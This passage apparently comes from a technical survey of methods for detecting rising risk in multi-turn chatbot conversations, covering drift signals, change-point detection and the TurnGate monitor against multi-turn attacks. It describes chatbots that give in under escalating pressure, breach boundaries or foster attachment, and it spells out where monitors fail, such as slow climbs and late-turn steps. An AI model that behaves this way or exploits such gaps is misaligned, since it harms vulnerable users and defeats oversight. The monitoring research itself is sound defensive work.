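The third signal measures whether the chatbot is giving in. Let rₜ be 1 if the reply at turn t contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 if it complies. The signal is the slope of r over the last w turns with the sign reversed:

S₃(t) = −slope(rₜ₋w₊₁, …, rₜ).

It is positive when refusals become rarer. (Mishra and colleagues first define the label as 1 for compliance and later call it a refusal indicator. Only the second version gives the intended sign.)

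If a chatbot refuses six times and then starts to comply, the signal over a six-turn window is 0.14 after one compliant reply, 0.23 after two and 0.26 after three. It then falls, reaching zero after six compliant replies, even though the chatbot is now answering everything. The same series appears if the user accepts the refusals and asks for recipes instead. The refusal trend therefore needs a second signal showing that the requests are still risky.

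The slope moves with the first changed reply, so the delay before an alarm depends on the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 requires three compliant replies. A threshold of 0.14 requires only one, but it also triggers an alarm whenever a chatbot answers an ordinary question after five refusals. Mishra and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a window of w turns always causes a delay of at least w turns. The delay grew roughly in proportion to the window in their simulations, but these used artificial signal values, with 50 series for each window width.

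Their default settings use a six-turn window and a warning level of 0.35. With yes-or-no labels, the slope over six turns can't exceed 0.26, so the warning would never trigger. They also use a rescaled signal in which a flat trend becomes 0.5, and on that scale every flat conversation would trigger the warning.

Refusal detection is another weak point. The reference software looks for words and phrases typical of refusals, and on 200 turns its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time. Some disagreement is reasonable, because Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe and a reply can be safe without being a refusal, but the comparison doesn't support the keyword method.

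Combining the three signals with fixed weights didn't solve these problems. On the first version of the test, the combined score had an AUC of only 0.60.

### A fast average minus a slow one

Another way to detect drift is to compare the recent level of the scores with their longer-term level. An exponential moving average updates at each turn by

mₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁.

The average follows new scores quickly when α is large and slowly when α is small. The drift measure is the fast average minus the slow one.

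The fast average here uses α = 0.5 and the slow one α = 0.1, and both start at the first score. In A the gap between them grows at every turn and reaches 0.20 at turn 10. In B it jumps to 0.14 at turn 6 and stays near 0.21 from turn 7 on. In C the spike alone produces a gap of 0.20, but two turns later it has shrunk to 0.03. C's gap gets about as large as the others but doesn't last. A rule that requires a gap above 0.1 for three turns in a row would therefore flag A and B at turn 8 and never flag C. However, these settings, like the earlier session threshold of 0.25, were fitted to three series that are already known.

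The gap can't detect a climb that is slow enough, because the slow average rises with it. For a steady rise of b per turn, the gap approaches b(1/α_slow − 1/α_fast), which is 8b with these settings. A conversation that takes eighty turns to go from 0.1 to 0.5 rises by 0.005 per turn, so its gap never exceeds 0.04. Ordinary variation between turns could easily hide a gap that small.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, apply the idea to embeddings instead of risk scores. They keep a fast and a slow average of the conversation's embeddings, rescale both to length 1 and compute

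Dₜ = 1 − s_fast · s_slow.

On 496 conversations, a simple classifier using this gap detected multi-turn attacks with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 using a single moving average and 0.66 using the last turn alone. The confidence intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues call the result promising but not decisive. Because the averages are of embeddings, the gap again measures a change of subject. Unlike the distance to the opening request, it shrinks once the conversation settles on the new subject.

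### Ten turns with a simulated patient

Some of the most detailed evidence that risk rises during conversations comes from SIM-VAIL, a mental-health audit that Weilnhammer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as validation of a belief or help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The 810 conversations lasted at most ten turns, with a median of eight.

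A judge scored each exchange from 1 to 10 without seeing the earlier ones. The scores for concerning behaviour rose with turn number, more steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. The rise came earlier when users sought emotional dependence or wanted the chatbot to glorify their state. The judge couldn't have been scoring earlier bad turns again, but part of the rise could still come from the user's messages, which it did see.

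The mean of a conversation's turn scores correlated at 0.87 with the score that a second judge gave to the whole conversation. This is a useful check on the turn scores, but it isn't evidence of drift, because the mean is the same whatever order the turns come in. If anything, it suggests that the second judge's score mostly reflects the average level. The squared correlation is 0.76, which leaves about a quarter of the variation to be explained by the order of events, context and disagreement between the judges.

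Weilnhammer and colleagues also sorted the conversations by the shape of their scores. They treated each conversation as a list of ten numbers and used k-means, an algorithm that places similar lists in the same group. It produced four groups:

- low risk, with almost no escalation
- gradual escalation over the conversation
- early escalation, where concerning behaviour appeared after the first turn and persisted
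- recovery, where the scores rose and then fell.

Only the second group clearly resembles drift as defined above. The groups also overlap considerably. The silhouette width, which compares how close each conversation is to its own group and to the nearest other group, averaged 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. Four groups gave the best value of any number from three to ten, but k-means finds groups even in data that vary continuously, so the four shapes may be convenient divisions rather than distinct kinds of conversation.

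### What stopping does to an average

The rise in scores is harder to interpret because the simulated users had instructions to elicit failures and ended a conversation once they judged that they had found one. A user who keeps looking for weak points will probably apply more pressure at turn 8 than at turn 2, so the scores would rise even if the chatbot's reaction to a given message never changed. Conversations with simulated users who had no vulnerability scored lower overall, but that difference doesn't show what caused the rise.

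Stopping causes a subtler problem. A chatbot that doesn't drift might, at every turn, give a bad reply, scored 8, with probability 0.2 and a good one, scored 2, otherwise. Suppose the simulated user stops at the first bad reply. The average score among conversations still running is 3.2 at every turn, but each stopped conversation ends on an 8, as in 2, 2, 2, 8. If an analyst fills in the missing turns by repeating the last score, the average rises smoothly from 3.2 at turn 1 to 6.0 at turn 5 and 7.4 at turn 10.

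Stopping conversations after a failure can also hide a rise in risk. If some chatbots fail early and others hardly ever fail, the conversations that reach turn 9 come mostly from the safer chatbots, so the average at that turn doesn't represent the whole group.

Before sorting the conversations into groups, Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each one ten values by repeating its last score where needed. They may also have used filled-in values in the statistical test of the rise, because the test has 7,289 degrees of freedom and the conversations contain only 6,329 turns, but they don't explain the difference.

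Stopping probably didn't create the whole pattern. Weilnhammer and colleagues continued the stopped conversations to turn ten and report that this had a negligible effect on the audit's outcomes. They also report that the filled-in scores did not drive the four groups. In most cases, the simulated users didn't stop at the first bad reply. For experiments on changing single messages, the team found 482 conversations that continued for at least one more turn after a reply scored 7 or higher. Pressure from the simulated users is harder to rule out as an explanation, and a fair test of drift would hold it constant.

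### Many steps can look like a slope

Even when a rise in the average score has nothing to do with conversations stopping, it may not come from drift. For example, nine conversations could each score 0.1 until they jump to 0.5 and stay there, with one jumping at each turn from 2 to 10. Their average would rise in a straight line from 0.10 to 0.50. It would differ from conversation A's score by less than 0.02 at every turn, although none of the nine conversations drifts.

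The average curves in SIM-VAIL, including the one for the gradual-escalation group, could come from conversations that drift steadily or from conversations that jump at different turns. This matters for the choice of monitor because a slope can give some warning before scores get high if individual conversations drift, but if they jump, the average slope gives no such warning in any one of them. The transcripts and turn scores are public, so researchers could fit a line and a step to each conversation and compare the fits. Noise in the scores would make the comparison less clear, since clinicians agreed with the judge only moderately on single exchanges.

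### The timing of the first failure

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how long chatbots keep to professional boundaries. They had GPT-5.2 play 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. A judge ended each conversation when the chatbot first breached a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine or taking on the role of a therapist. One simulated patient, a newly sober father who distrusted the health system, got Gemini to agree to check on him confidentially every night.

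In one version of the test, the patients followed a script that began with everyday matters and escalated. In the other, they adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the chatbot had softened. Breaches occurred in almost the same share of conversations, 87.3% with the script and 88% with adaptive patients. But in conversations that had a breach, it came at turn 9.21 on average with the script and at turn 4.64 with adaptive patients.

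If the chatbot didn't wear down and the chance of a first breach were the same at every turn, a total of about 87% over 20 turns would require a chance of about 10% per turn, and the average breach would come at about turn 7. With the script, breaches came later than that on average, so the risk per turn must have been higher in later turns. This is expected from a script that starts with small talk, whether or not the chatbot's resistance weakens. With adaptive patients, breaches came earlier than turn 7 on average, which suggests that many conversations failed quickly and the rest were harder to break.

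The timing of failures therefore depended heavily on how the user behaved. The study also can't show a gradual decline, because the judge recorded only whether a breach had happened. A chatbot that gave slightly stronger reassurances at every turn and one that suddenly made a promise at turn 9 would get the same result. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the limits of yes-or-no criteria and plan to model severity on a continuous scale.

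### Drift without an adversary

Real users who aren't trying to provoke a failure provide a useful comparison. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 people aged 65 and over talked to a voice assistant over three days. Each session had a goal, such as discussing memory problems or planning more exercise. In this study, "drift" means any reply that departs from the session's plan, harmful or not, such as one that asks several unrelated questions at once or gives advice during an assessment.

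Across 449 sessions, a language model labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 replies (10.5%) as drift. In five of the six session types, these replies were less common early on and peaked later. The rise was clearest in physical wellness sessions, where the share went from 3% in the first tenth to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through.

Departures rose here even though nobody was trying to cause them, but the evidence is tentative. Viranda and colleagues did not test the pattern over time statistically, and they consider the drift labels less reliable than their other measures. The sessions also had a fixed order, and those on physical wellness moved from goals and reflection to making a plan, so the assistant may have been worse at planning than at asking questions. Varying the order of the tasks would help to separate the effect of the task from that of the conversation's length.

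### When drift levels off

Several of these results suggest that risk rises and then levels off or falls, which a straight line can't capture. In SIM-VAIL, risk stayed high in the early-escalation group after its initial rise and came back down in the recovery group. In the physical-wellness sessions, departures peaked well before the end. Some levelling off is inevitable on a bounded scale, since a conversation that has reached 10 out of 10 can't score any higher. The conversations in these studies were also too short to show whether a plateau would last for hundreds of turns.

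Measures that respond only to change can miss risk that has risen and then levelled off. Suppose a conversation's risk score starts at 0.10 and at each turn moves a third of the remaining distance towards 0.50. Its five-turn slope is 0.079 at turn 5 but only 0.010 at turn 10, when the score has reached 0.49. A monitor that cleared its warning when the slope flattened would do so while the score was near its highest, so it needs to track the level of the scores as well.

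## Step changes: finding an abrupt shift in a finished conversation

A step change is an abrupt and lasting shift in the level of the scores, such as the jump at turn 6 of conversation B. Neither a mean nor a slope can locate such a shift. Statisticians call the turn where a series changes behaviour a change point. According to Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, the first methods for finding change points date from the 1950s and were used in industrial quality control. The methods below are retrospective, meaning that they use the whole series, including the turns after the change. Raising an alarm during a conversation requires online methods.

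### The best single split

The simplest method cuts the series after some turn k, takes the mean of the scores on each side, and adds up the squared distances of the scores from their own mean:

E(k) = Σₜ≤ₖ (xₜ − x̄₁)² + Σₜ>ₖ (xₜ − x̄₂)².

A ten-turn conversation can be cut in nine places, and the best cut is the one with the smallest E. In B, cutting after turn 5 gives mean scores of 0.12 before the cut and 0.476 after it, with E about 0.0035. Moving the cut one turn earlier or later raises E to about 0.10, so the location is clear.

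With no cut at all, B's error is 0.320. The reduction that a cut achieves equals

[k(n − k)/n] · (x̄₂ − x̄₁)²,

which for B is 2.5 × 0.356² ≈ 0.317. The first factor is largest in the middle of the series. A jump of the same height after turn 9 would reduce the error by only 0.114, so late steps are harder to find than central ones.

The square root of this reduction is called the CUSUM statistic. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, use it to find where a document passes from a human author to a language model. They score each sentence and look for shifts in the scores, much as a conversation monitor does. Their theory requires the squared jump, multiplied by the length of the shortest segment, to exceed a multiple of the noise variance. If the jump is half as large, the new level therefore has to last four times as long. They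 also found that scores for short texts are less reliable, so they give those scores less weight. The same adjustment would probably help with conversations, where a turn may be only "ok, go on" and a two-line reply.

Software differs in how it numbers a change, which can cause confusion. Truong and colleagues use the last point before the change (turn 5 in B), while other authors use the first point after it (turn 6).

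### Step or slope

Every conversation has a best cut, even one whose scores never shift abruptly. Comparing the cut's squared error with that of a straight line distinguishes a step from drift.

| Conversation | Flat line | Sloping line | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (drift) | 0.167 | 0.0003 | 0.042 |
| B (step) | 0.320 | 0.072 | 0.0035 |
| C (one spike) | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.206 |

The step fits conversation B better than the sloped line does, with about a twentieth of the error. In A the sloped line fits better, with less than a hundredth of the step's error. The best cut in A is also poorly determined, because cutting after turn 5 gives an error of 0.0417 and cutting after turn 6 gives 0.0420. In C neither model does much better than a flat line, which is right for a conversation with one odd question.

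The three series have very little noise, so comparisons on real data will be closer. The step also has a slight advantage because the analyst can choose among nine cuts. If the step fits only slightly better, that is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt shift.

A running average makes B's jump look like a climb, which also makes this comparison unreliable. The sloping line then fits about as well as the best step (0.0060 against 0.0062), and the best cut moves to after turn 6. Local scores are therefore better for finding abrupt changes, when they are available.

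### What the penalty decides

A long conversation may change more than once. Every extra cut lowers the squared error or leaves it the same, and cutting between all ten turns brings it to zero, so the error alone can't determine how many changes there were. The usual solution is to charge for each one. The analyst looks for the set of cuts that minimises

(total squared error) + βm,

where m is the number of cuts and β is the penalty. A cut survives only if it helps to reduce the error by more than it costs. These are the results of an exact search at three penalties:

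| Penalty β | A (drift) | B (step) | C (one spike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Changes after turns 4 and 7 | Change after turn 5 | Changes after turns 4 and 5 |
| 0.05 | Change after turn 5 | Change after turn 5 | Changes after turns 4 and 5 |
| 0.15 | None | Change after turn 5 | None |

The result for B is the same for any penalty between about 0.001 and 0.31. In A, the number and position of the changes depend on the penalty, which is a good reason to distrust them. Running the search over a range of penalties is therefore useful, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) describes a fast way to do this.

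The penalty β can also be set with a standard formula. For changes in the mean, the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for trading fit against complexity, sets β = σ² log n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. B's scores scatter around their two levels with σ ≈ 0.021, which gives a penalty of about 0.001. With this formula, the method finds the one real step in B but splits A into five levels of two turns each. The formula assumes that scores are flat between changes, so when they slope, the method adds enough steps to approximate the slope.

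Changing the cost function for a segment handles this problem better than adjusting the penalty. Truong and colleagues describe cost functions based on how well a regression line, rather than a mean, fits each segment. With β = 0.05 and segments of at least three turns, this approach detects no change in A and one in B. However, sloped lines can also fit the scores around a spike, and the same settings produce two detected changes in C.

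### Binary segmentation and PELT

The table above came from an exact search, but many analysts use a shortcut called binary segmentation. It finds the best single cut in the whole series and keeps it if the reduction in error exceeds the penalty. It then repeats this on each piece until no further cut reduces the error by more than the penalty.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, point out that binary segmentation doesn't always find the best set of cuts, and C shows why. Isolating the novelist's question takes two cuts, which together reduce the error by 0.227. The best single cut reduces it by only 0.023, so with a penalty of 0.05 the method makes no cuts. That happens to be convenient here, but for the same reason the method could miss a risky stretch in the middle of a long conversation that begins and ends harmlessly.

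Killick and colleagues' own method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), finds the best set of cuts without trying every combination. It works through the series from left to right. If F(s) is the lowest penalised cost of the first s turns, then

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) + β],

where C is the squared error of the last segment and F(0) = −β. In B, with β = 0.05, F(5) is 0.001, the error of the five low scores with no cut. F(10) is then 0.001 + 0.0025 + 0.05 ≈ 0.054, much less than the 0.320 for no change.

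The search can permanently prune t if F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) is at least F(s), because cutting at s will then always be at least as good as letting the segment that began after t run past s. By turn 7 of B, the search has ruled out an opening segment that continues past that turn.

In simulations, Killick and colleagues found PELT substantially more accurate than binary segmentation, though slower. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the series only under certain conditions, one of which is that the number of changes also grows. Speed hardly matters for conversations. Ten turns have 512 possible sets of cuts, which a computer can list in full, and even without pruning, a 3,000-turn conversation requires computing about 4.5 million segment costs.

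Either search can also impose a minimum segment length, which sets how long a shift must last to count as one. At β = 0.05, the exact search puts C's spike in its own segment. With a minimum of two turns, it still reports a risky segment, made up of turns 5 and 6. With a minimum of three, it reports nothing, but it would also miss a real step in the last two turns.

### Significance in a short series

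Ten random scores will still have a best cut, and it will often look convincing. Testing nine cuts raises the chance of a false discovery, just as tracking several risks does. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false discovery at the 5% level would be 37%. These tests share the same ten scores, so they aren't independent, but the chance is still well above 5%.

A permutation test corrects for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. The analyst records the largest reduction in error over all nine cuts, then repeats the search for every possible order of the scores. The p-value is the share of orders in which the largest reduction is at least as large as in the real order. *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (2026) takes the maximum over all cuts and calibrates it by shuffling in this way.

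For B, another order gives as large a shift only if it puts the five low scores in one half and the five high scores in the other. Of the 252 ways to choose which five scores come first, two do this (all the low ones or all the high ones), so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. It is two-sided because a fall counts as much as a rise.

C's p-value is above 0.8. If the novelist's question had come at turn 10, a cut after turn 9 would fit almost perfectly, but the test would still not find a significant shift. Two of the ten possible positions for a single spike are at an end of the conversation, so the p-value would be 0.2.

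A also gets 2/252, because its five lowest scores come first too and no other order produces a better cut than the real one or its mirror image. The test assumes that the turns are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely, and a steady climb violates this assumption just as a jump does. A small p-value therefore shows that something changed over the conversation, but the analyst still needs the comparison with a straight line to call the change a step.

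Short series also limit how small the p-value can get. With six turns, a perfect step in the middle gives 2/20 = 0.10, and a conversation needs eight turns before such a step can reach the 5% level (2/70 ≈ 0.03). In a ten-turn conversation, a perfect step after turn 8 gives 0.044 and one after turn 9 gives 0.2. The test would therefore miss a conversation of this length that turned dangerous only on its last turn, however dangerous it became.

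Looking for several changes creates further problems. *Random Forests for Change Point Detection* (2022) warns that testing every segment produced by binary segmentation typically leads to false positives. The analyst also can't pick out a suspicious stretch and then run an ordinary permutation test on it, because the stretch was chosen for the order of its scores. *Interval Localization for Multiple Change-points with Error Rate Control* (2026) solves this by searching the odd-numbered points and testing the even-numbered ones. That works for long series, but a ten-turn conversation leaves only five scores for the test, and five scores can't give a p-value below 0.1.

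### Neighbouring turns resemble each other

Shuffling also assumes that a turn's score doesn't depend on its neighbours, but in conversation it usually will. People stay on a subject for several turns, and a chatbot that has adopted a tone tends to keep it. If each score is computed from the whole conversation so far, neighbouring scores are also based on mostly the same text.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight things a chatbot might do that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. A simple classifier selects likely cases, and a language-model judge confirms or rejects them. The detectors flagged at least one of the eight behaviours in 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies, which came from 705 real conversations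 in a collection of chats involving delusion-linked behaviour.

The detections clustered. After a reply in which the chatbot claimed to have emotions, the next reply was about 3.6 times as likely to contain such a claim as a random reply from the collection. For encouraging attachment, the figure was 7.3. Akpinar and colleagues left out encouragement to violate someone's privacy because it was too rare to measure. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply far more often than expected by chance.

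This doesn't quite establish that one turn affects the next, because the comparison is with the average over all conversations, and conversations differ. Suppose a chatbot encourages attachment in 40% of its replies in one conversation out of five and never in the others. The overall rate is 8%, but after one such reply the chance of another is 40%, five times as high, even if the replies within each conversation are independent. The permutation test would still be valid here, because it only shuffles turns within a conversation. Akpinar and colleagues could separate the two explanations by shuffling their detections within each conversation and seeing how much of the clustering remains.

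If neighbouring scores depend on each other, the test gives too many false discoveries. Suppose each score in a ten-turn conversation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. The difference between the mean scores of the first and last five turns then has about 1.85 times the variance it would have if the scores were independent. Large gaps between the halves therefore arise by chance more often than in the shuffled series, because shuffling removes the correlation.

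One remedy is to shuffle blocks of neighbouring turns. *Detecting Multiple Change Points Using Adaptive Regression Splines* (2018) does this for brain recordings and sets the block length from the measured correlation. Shuffling B's scores in blocks of two gives 120 possible orders, four of which do as well as the real one, so the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.033. Blocks this short don't correct for dependence over longer stretches, and ten turns are too few to estimate how far it extends. Another option is a cost function that predicts each score from earlier ones in the same segment, but this requires even more data.

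### A test on political podcasts

The closest thing to a test of these methods on conversation is a study of human speech, *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (Rizwan, Deb and colleagues, 2025). The researchers transcribed 52 American political podcasts and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of segments of up to about a minute. They then collected 21-segment stretches, each centred on a segment scoring at least 0.7. Three annotators marked the change points in the 100 most toxic stretches from right-leaning shows and the 100 most toxic from left-leaning shows.

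The team tried several search methods with four cost functions from Truong and colleagues' software. Only one, a kernel cost, found any change points. It measures how similar the scores within a segment are to one another, so it can respond to changes in spread as well as in the mean. The penalty may explain why squared error, one of the other three, found none. A series that sits at 0.2 with one peak of 0.8 has a total squared error of only 0.34, so a penalty of 1 would rule out every cut.

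These are the average results for the right-leaning shows. A reported change point counted as correct if it fell within one segment of an annotated one. Precision is the share of reported changes that were correct, and recall is the share of annotated changes that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel search | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| PELT | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Bottom-up merging of small segments | 0.24 | 0.72 |
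| Binary segmentation | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o with audio | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Binary segmentation did worst by a wide margin, plausibly because it handles a peak in the middle poorly and every stretch was constructed to have one there. The kernel search found about three-quarters of the annotated changes, but more than half of the changes it reported were wrong. On left-leaning shows, the kernel search's precision fell to 0.30 and its recall to 0.45. GPT-4o, which was given the audio as well as the scores, was somewhat more precise but missed about half the changes.

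Part of the shortfall comes from the human annotations used as the target. Rizwan and colleagues asked the annotators to consider shifts in tone and topic as well as toxicity, but an algorithm that receives only toxicity scores can't detect a change of topic. The annotators also disagreed a great deal. On the right-leaning shows, they marked 614 different points between them, only 266 of which had majority support.

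Rizwan and colleagues conclude that such methods could monitor toxicity in real time. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the algorithms received all 21 segments, including the ten after the peak. The experiment also can't show how often the methods would report changes in calm conversations, because every stretch contained a toxic peak.

### Cause and harm

A step at turn 6 has many possible causes. The user may have revealed a purpose or just changed the subject. The chatbot's answers may have become less cautious, or the operator may have switched to another model. The scoring model may have reacted to a word that has little to do with risk. A novelist who spends five turns on a character's childhood and the next five on how that character poisons her husband could produce the same scores as B.

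*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general limitation that these methods don't explain the changes they find. Its software gives a language model the date and size of each change and asks for a historical event that might account for it. For a conversation, a model could be given the turns on either side of the change instead. This could save a reviewer time, but a model asked to explain a change will probably offer an explanation even when the change is noise.

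The same software runs ten detection algorithms and, with a typical setting, keeps the changes that at least five of them find, on the grounds that no single algorithm is best for every series. This gives some protection against the quirks of one method, but less against a mistake that several share. For example, several methods that look for flat segments could all wrongly find a step in A.

A jump in the scores shows only that the scorer's output moved to a new level and stayed there, not that anyone was harmed. Akpinar and colleagues likewise write that their detections are not evidence of harm to any individual and should not be used to judge particular users or conversations. Like a slope, a search for jumps misses harm that is steady from the first turn.

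## Turning points: competing definitions

A turning point is a turn that alters the later course of a conversation. It need not coincide with a step change in the risk scores. For example, a chatbot might agree at turn 2 to play a character, with no visible effect on the scores, and answer a dangerous question at turn 8 only because it is still in that role. The turning point is arguably turn 2, even though the scores jump at turn 8. Researchers have proposed several definitions that could settle such cases, but these definitions often identify different turns. Some require only the risk scores, while others require the text, a forecast or a rerun of the conversation.

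### Jumps, crossings and reversals

The simplest rule looks for a large change between neighbouring turns. The newsletter writer arksher, in *The Trajectory Problem*, gives each output a safety score and calls a change of at least 0.20 in either direction a turning point. Higher scores mean safer outputs there, but the rule ignores direction, so it works the same way on risk scores:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≥ 0.20.

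In conversation B, this rule flags turn 6, where the score rises from 0.13 to 0.46. In C, it flags turn 5, where the score rises from 0.12 to 0.62 after the novelist's grim question, and turn 6, where the score falls back to 0.14. It flags nothing in A, whose largest change is 0.06. The rule misses one of the two unsafe conversations and flags the harmless one twice. Counting only rises would remove C's second flag but not its first. Lowering the required change to 0.06 would flag A at turns 5 and 7, but also a small dip in B at turn 8.

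The newsletter warns that a slow decline over eight turns is more dangerous than one sharp drop, because reviewers are less likely to notice it. Its own rule can't detect such a decline. In another of its examples, a safety score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over two turns. If the score fell evenly, it dropped by 0.15 each turn, and the rule would flag neither drop.

Noise causes the opposite error. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of neighbouring pairs of scores in a flat conversation will differ by 0.20 or more.

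A second rule places the turning point at the first score that reaches a fixed level. Weilnhammer and colleagues use it in their mental-health audit, where the "inflection point" is the first reply that the judge scored at 7 or more out of 10. (In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the way it bends.) In B, every level from 0.15 to 0.46 gives turn 6. In A, a level of 0.20 gives turn 4, 0.30 gives turn 6, 0.40 gives turn 8 and 0.45 gives turn 9. Nothing special happens at any of these turns in A, so in a drifting conversation the rule mostly measures how far the score has climbed. If a conversation starts above the level, the rule picks turn 1, although there is no earlier turn for the conversation to change from.

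A third rule defines a turning point as a reversal, where rising scores start to fall or falling scores start to rise. Scores in A rise at every turn, so it has no reversals. B has five tiny ones, at turns 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. Turn 6 isn't a reversal because scores rise both before and after it. Requiring a rise of at least 0.20 followed by a fall of at least 0.20 removes all five and leaves a turning point only in C, the one safe conversation.

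Reversals are more useful when a conversation recovers. Suppose that in a fourth conversation, D, a man comes to believe that his neighbours are poisoning his water. The chatbot goes along with him for six turns, then changes its approach at turn 7 and suggests having the water tested and calling his doctor. The risk scores are 0.12, 0.18, 0.27, 0.38, 0.50, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.13. These are the turns that each rule picks:

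| Rule | A (drift) | B (step) | C (one spike) | D (recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of at least 0.20 | None | 6 | 5 and 6 | None |
| First score of at least 0.45 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Rise, then fall, of at least 0.20 | None | None | 5 | 6 |

Only the reversal rule detects D's recovery. However, it marks turn 6, the last turn before the improvement, rather than turn 7, where the chatbot did something different. It also can't mark turn 6 until turn 8, when the fall from the peak first exceeds 0.20.

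### The reply that completes a harmful act

For deliberate misuse, a more concrete question is when the user has learned enough to act. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases a definition and a monitor, TurnGate, on this question. TurnGate checks each reply before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it.

Let xₜ be the conversation so far, including the latest message and the candidate reply, and let g be the user's harmful aim. The function Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if the information in xₜ would allow a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is

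t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1},

or infinity if no turn meets the condition. Blocking at t* prevents the harm and leaves every earlier answer available. Blocking before t* risks refusing harmless users, and blocking afterwards is too late.

The closure turn depends on the candidate reply, so two conversations with identical user messages can have different closure turns. If the user in B asks how to find out whether a match has savings, a refusal gives him nothing, general advice may leave him short of what he needs, and a detailed method may complete his plan. The first reply that complies with a harmful request need not be the closure turn, since it may supply only part of what the user needs.

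None of the three original series shows which turn is the closure turn. In A, a bland reply at turn 7 might supply the last missing detail, and the riskier-looking turns after it might add nothing. Recovery does not undo closure, because the user keeps the information. The definition is harder to apply when a vulnerable user comes to harm gradually, as in D, where the man has no harmful aim that a reply could complete.

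### How the TurnGate data set marks closure

To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID). For each of 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity, an automated attacker searched a tree of possible conversations. At each branching point, it proposed several innocent-looking questions, sent them to GPT-5.2 and read the answers. A language-model judge checked whether the attacker had enough information to achieve the harmful aim. If so, the search ended and that turn became t*. If not, the attacker continued or went back to an earlier point and tried another route.

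Repeated searches produced 20 conversations per request, or 8,000 in total. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that the information was sufficient at t* and insufficient one turn earlier. The data set also contains 8,000 conversations based on 400 harmless requests with similar technical vocabulary.

Every harmful conversation ends at t*, so the data contain no examples of what happens after closure. The harmless conversations get t* = ∞ because the original request was harmless, not because a judge checked that their contents couldn't help anyone do harm. A curious student and an attacker could have the same conversation word for word, and the labels would still differ. No monitor can separate such pairs, because it doesn't have access to g.

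Shen and colleagues describe their labels as estimates because the exact turn can depend on what the attacker already knows and on the choice of judge. A trained chemist, for example, may need only the last of five answers.

### What the TurnGate tests found

TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter model. Its training began with labelled examples and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking at the closure turn and penalised it for blocking early, missing closure or interrupting a harmless conversation. These are results on requests that it had not seen in training:

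| Monitor | Blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations not interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
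| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations in time, but half of those blocks came before the closure turn. Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20.2 percentage points. Early blocks rose by 13.1 points and exact blocks by 7.1, so most of the gain came from stopping conversations before the closure turn.

Shen and colleagues also give early blocks partial credit, equal to the blocking turn divided by the closure turn. For example, a block at turn 2 gets 0.5 if closure comes at turn 4. The average credit for early blocks was about 0.46, so on average they came slightly less than halfway to closure. TurnGate may often be detecting a suspicious line of questioning rather than closure itself, though that is still useful.

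Shen and colleagues state that training on whole-conversation labels did consistently worse than turn-level training, but their results contradict this. The same model with plain turn-level training, which isn't in the table above, blocked at the right turn in only 16.3% of harmful conversations and missed 73.8%. Turn labels helped once the researchers gave more weight to the more consequential decisions, and reinforcement learning helped further.

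The value of reading the candidate reply is also less clear than the definition suggests. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it saw the replies than when it saw only the user's messages, although it also interrupted fewer harmless conversations. But the two setups also used different instructions, one to judge whether the current exchange was harmful and the other to judge whether the user's requests, taken together, were malicious. Isolating the effect of the reply would require training the same monitor with and without it.

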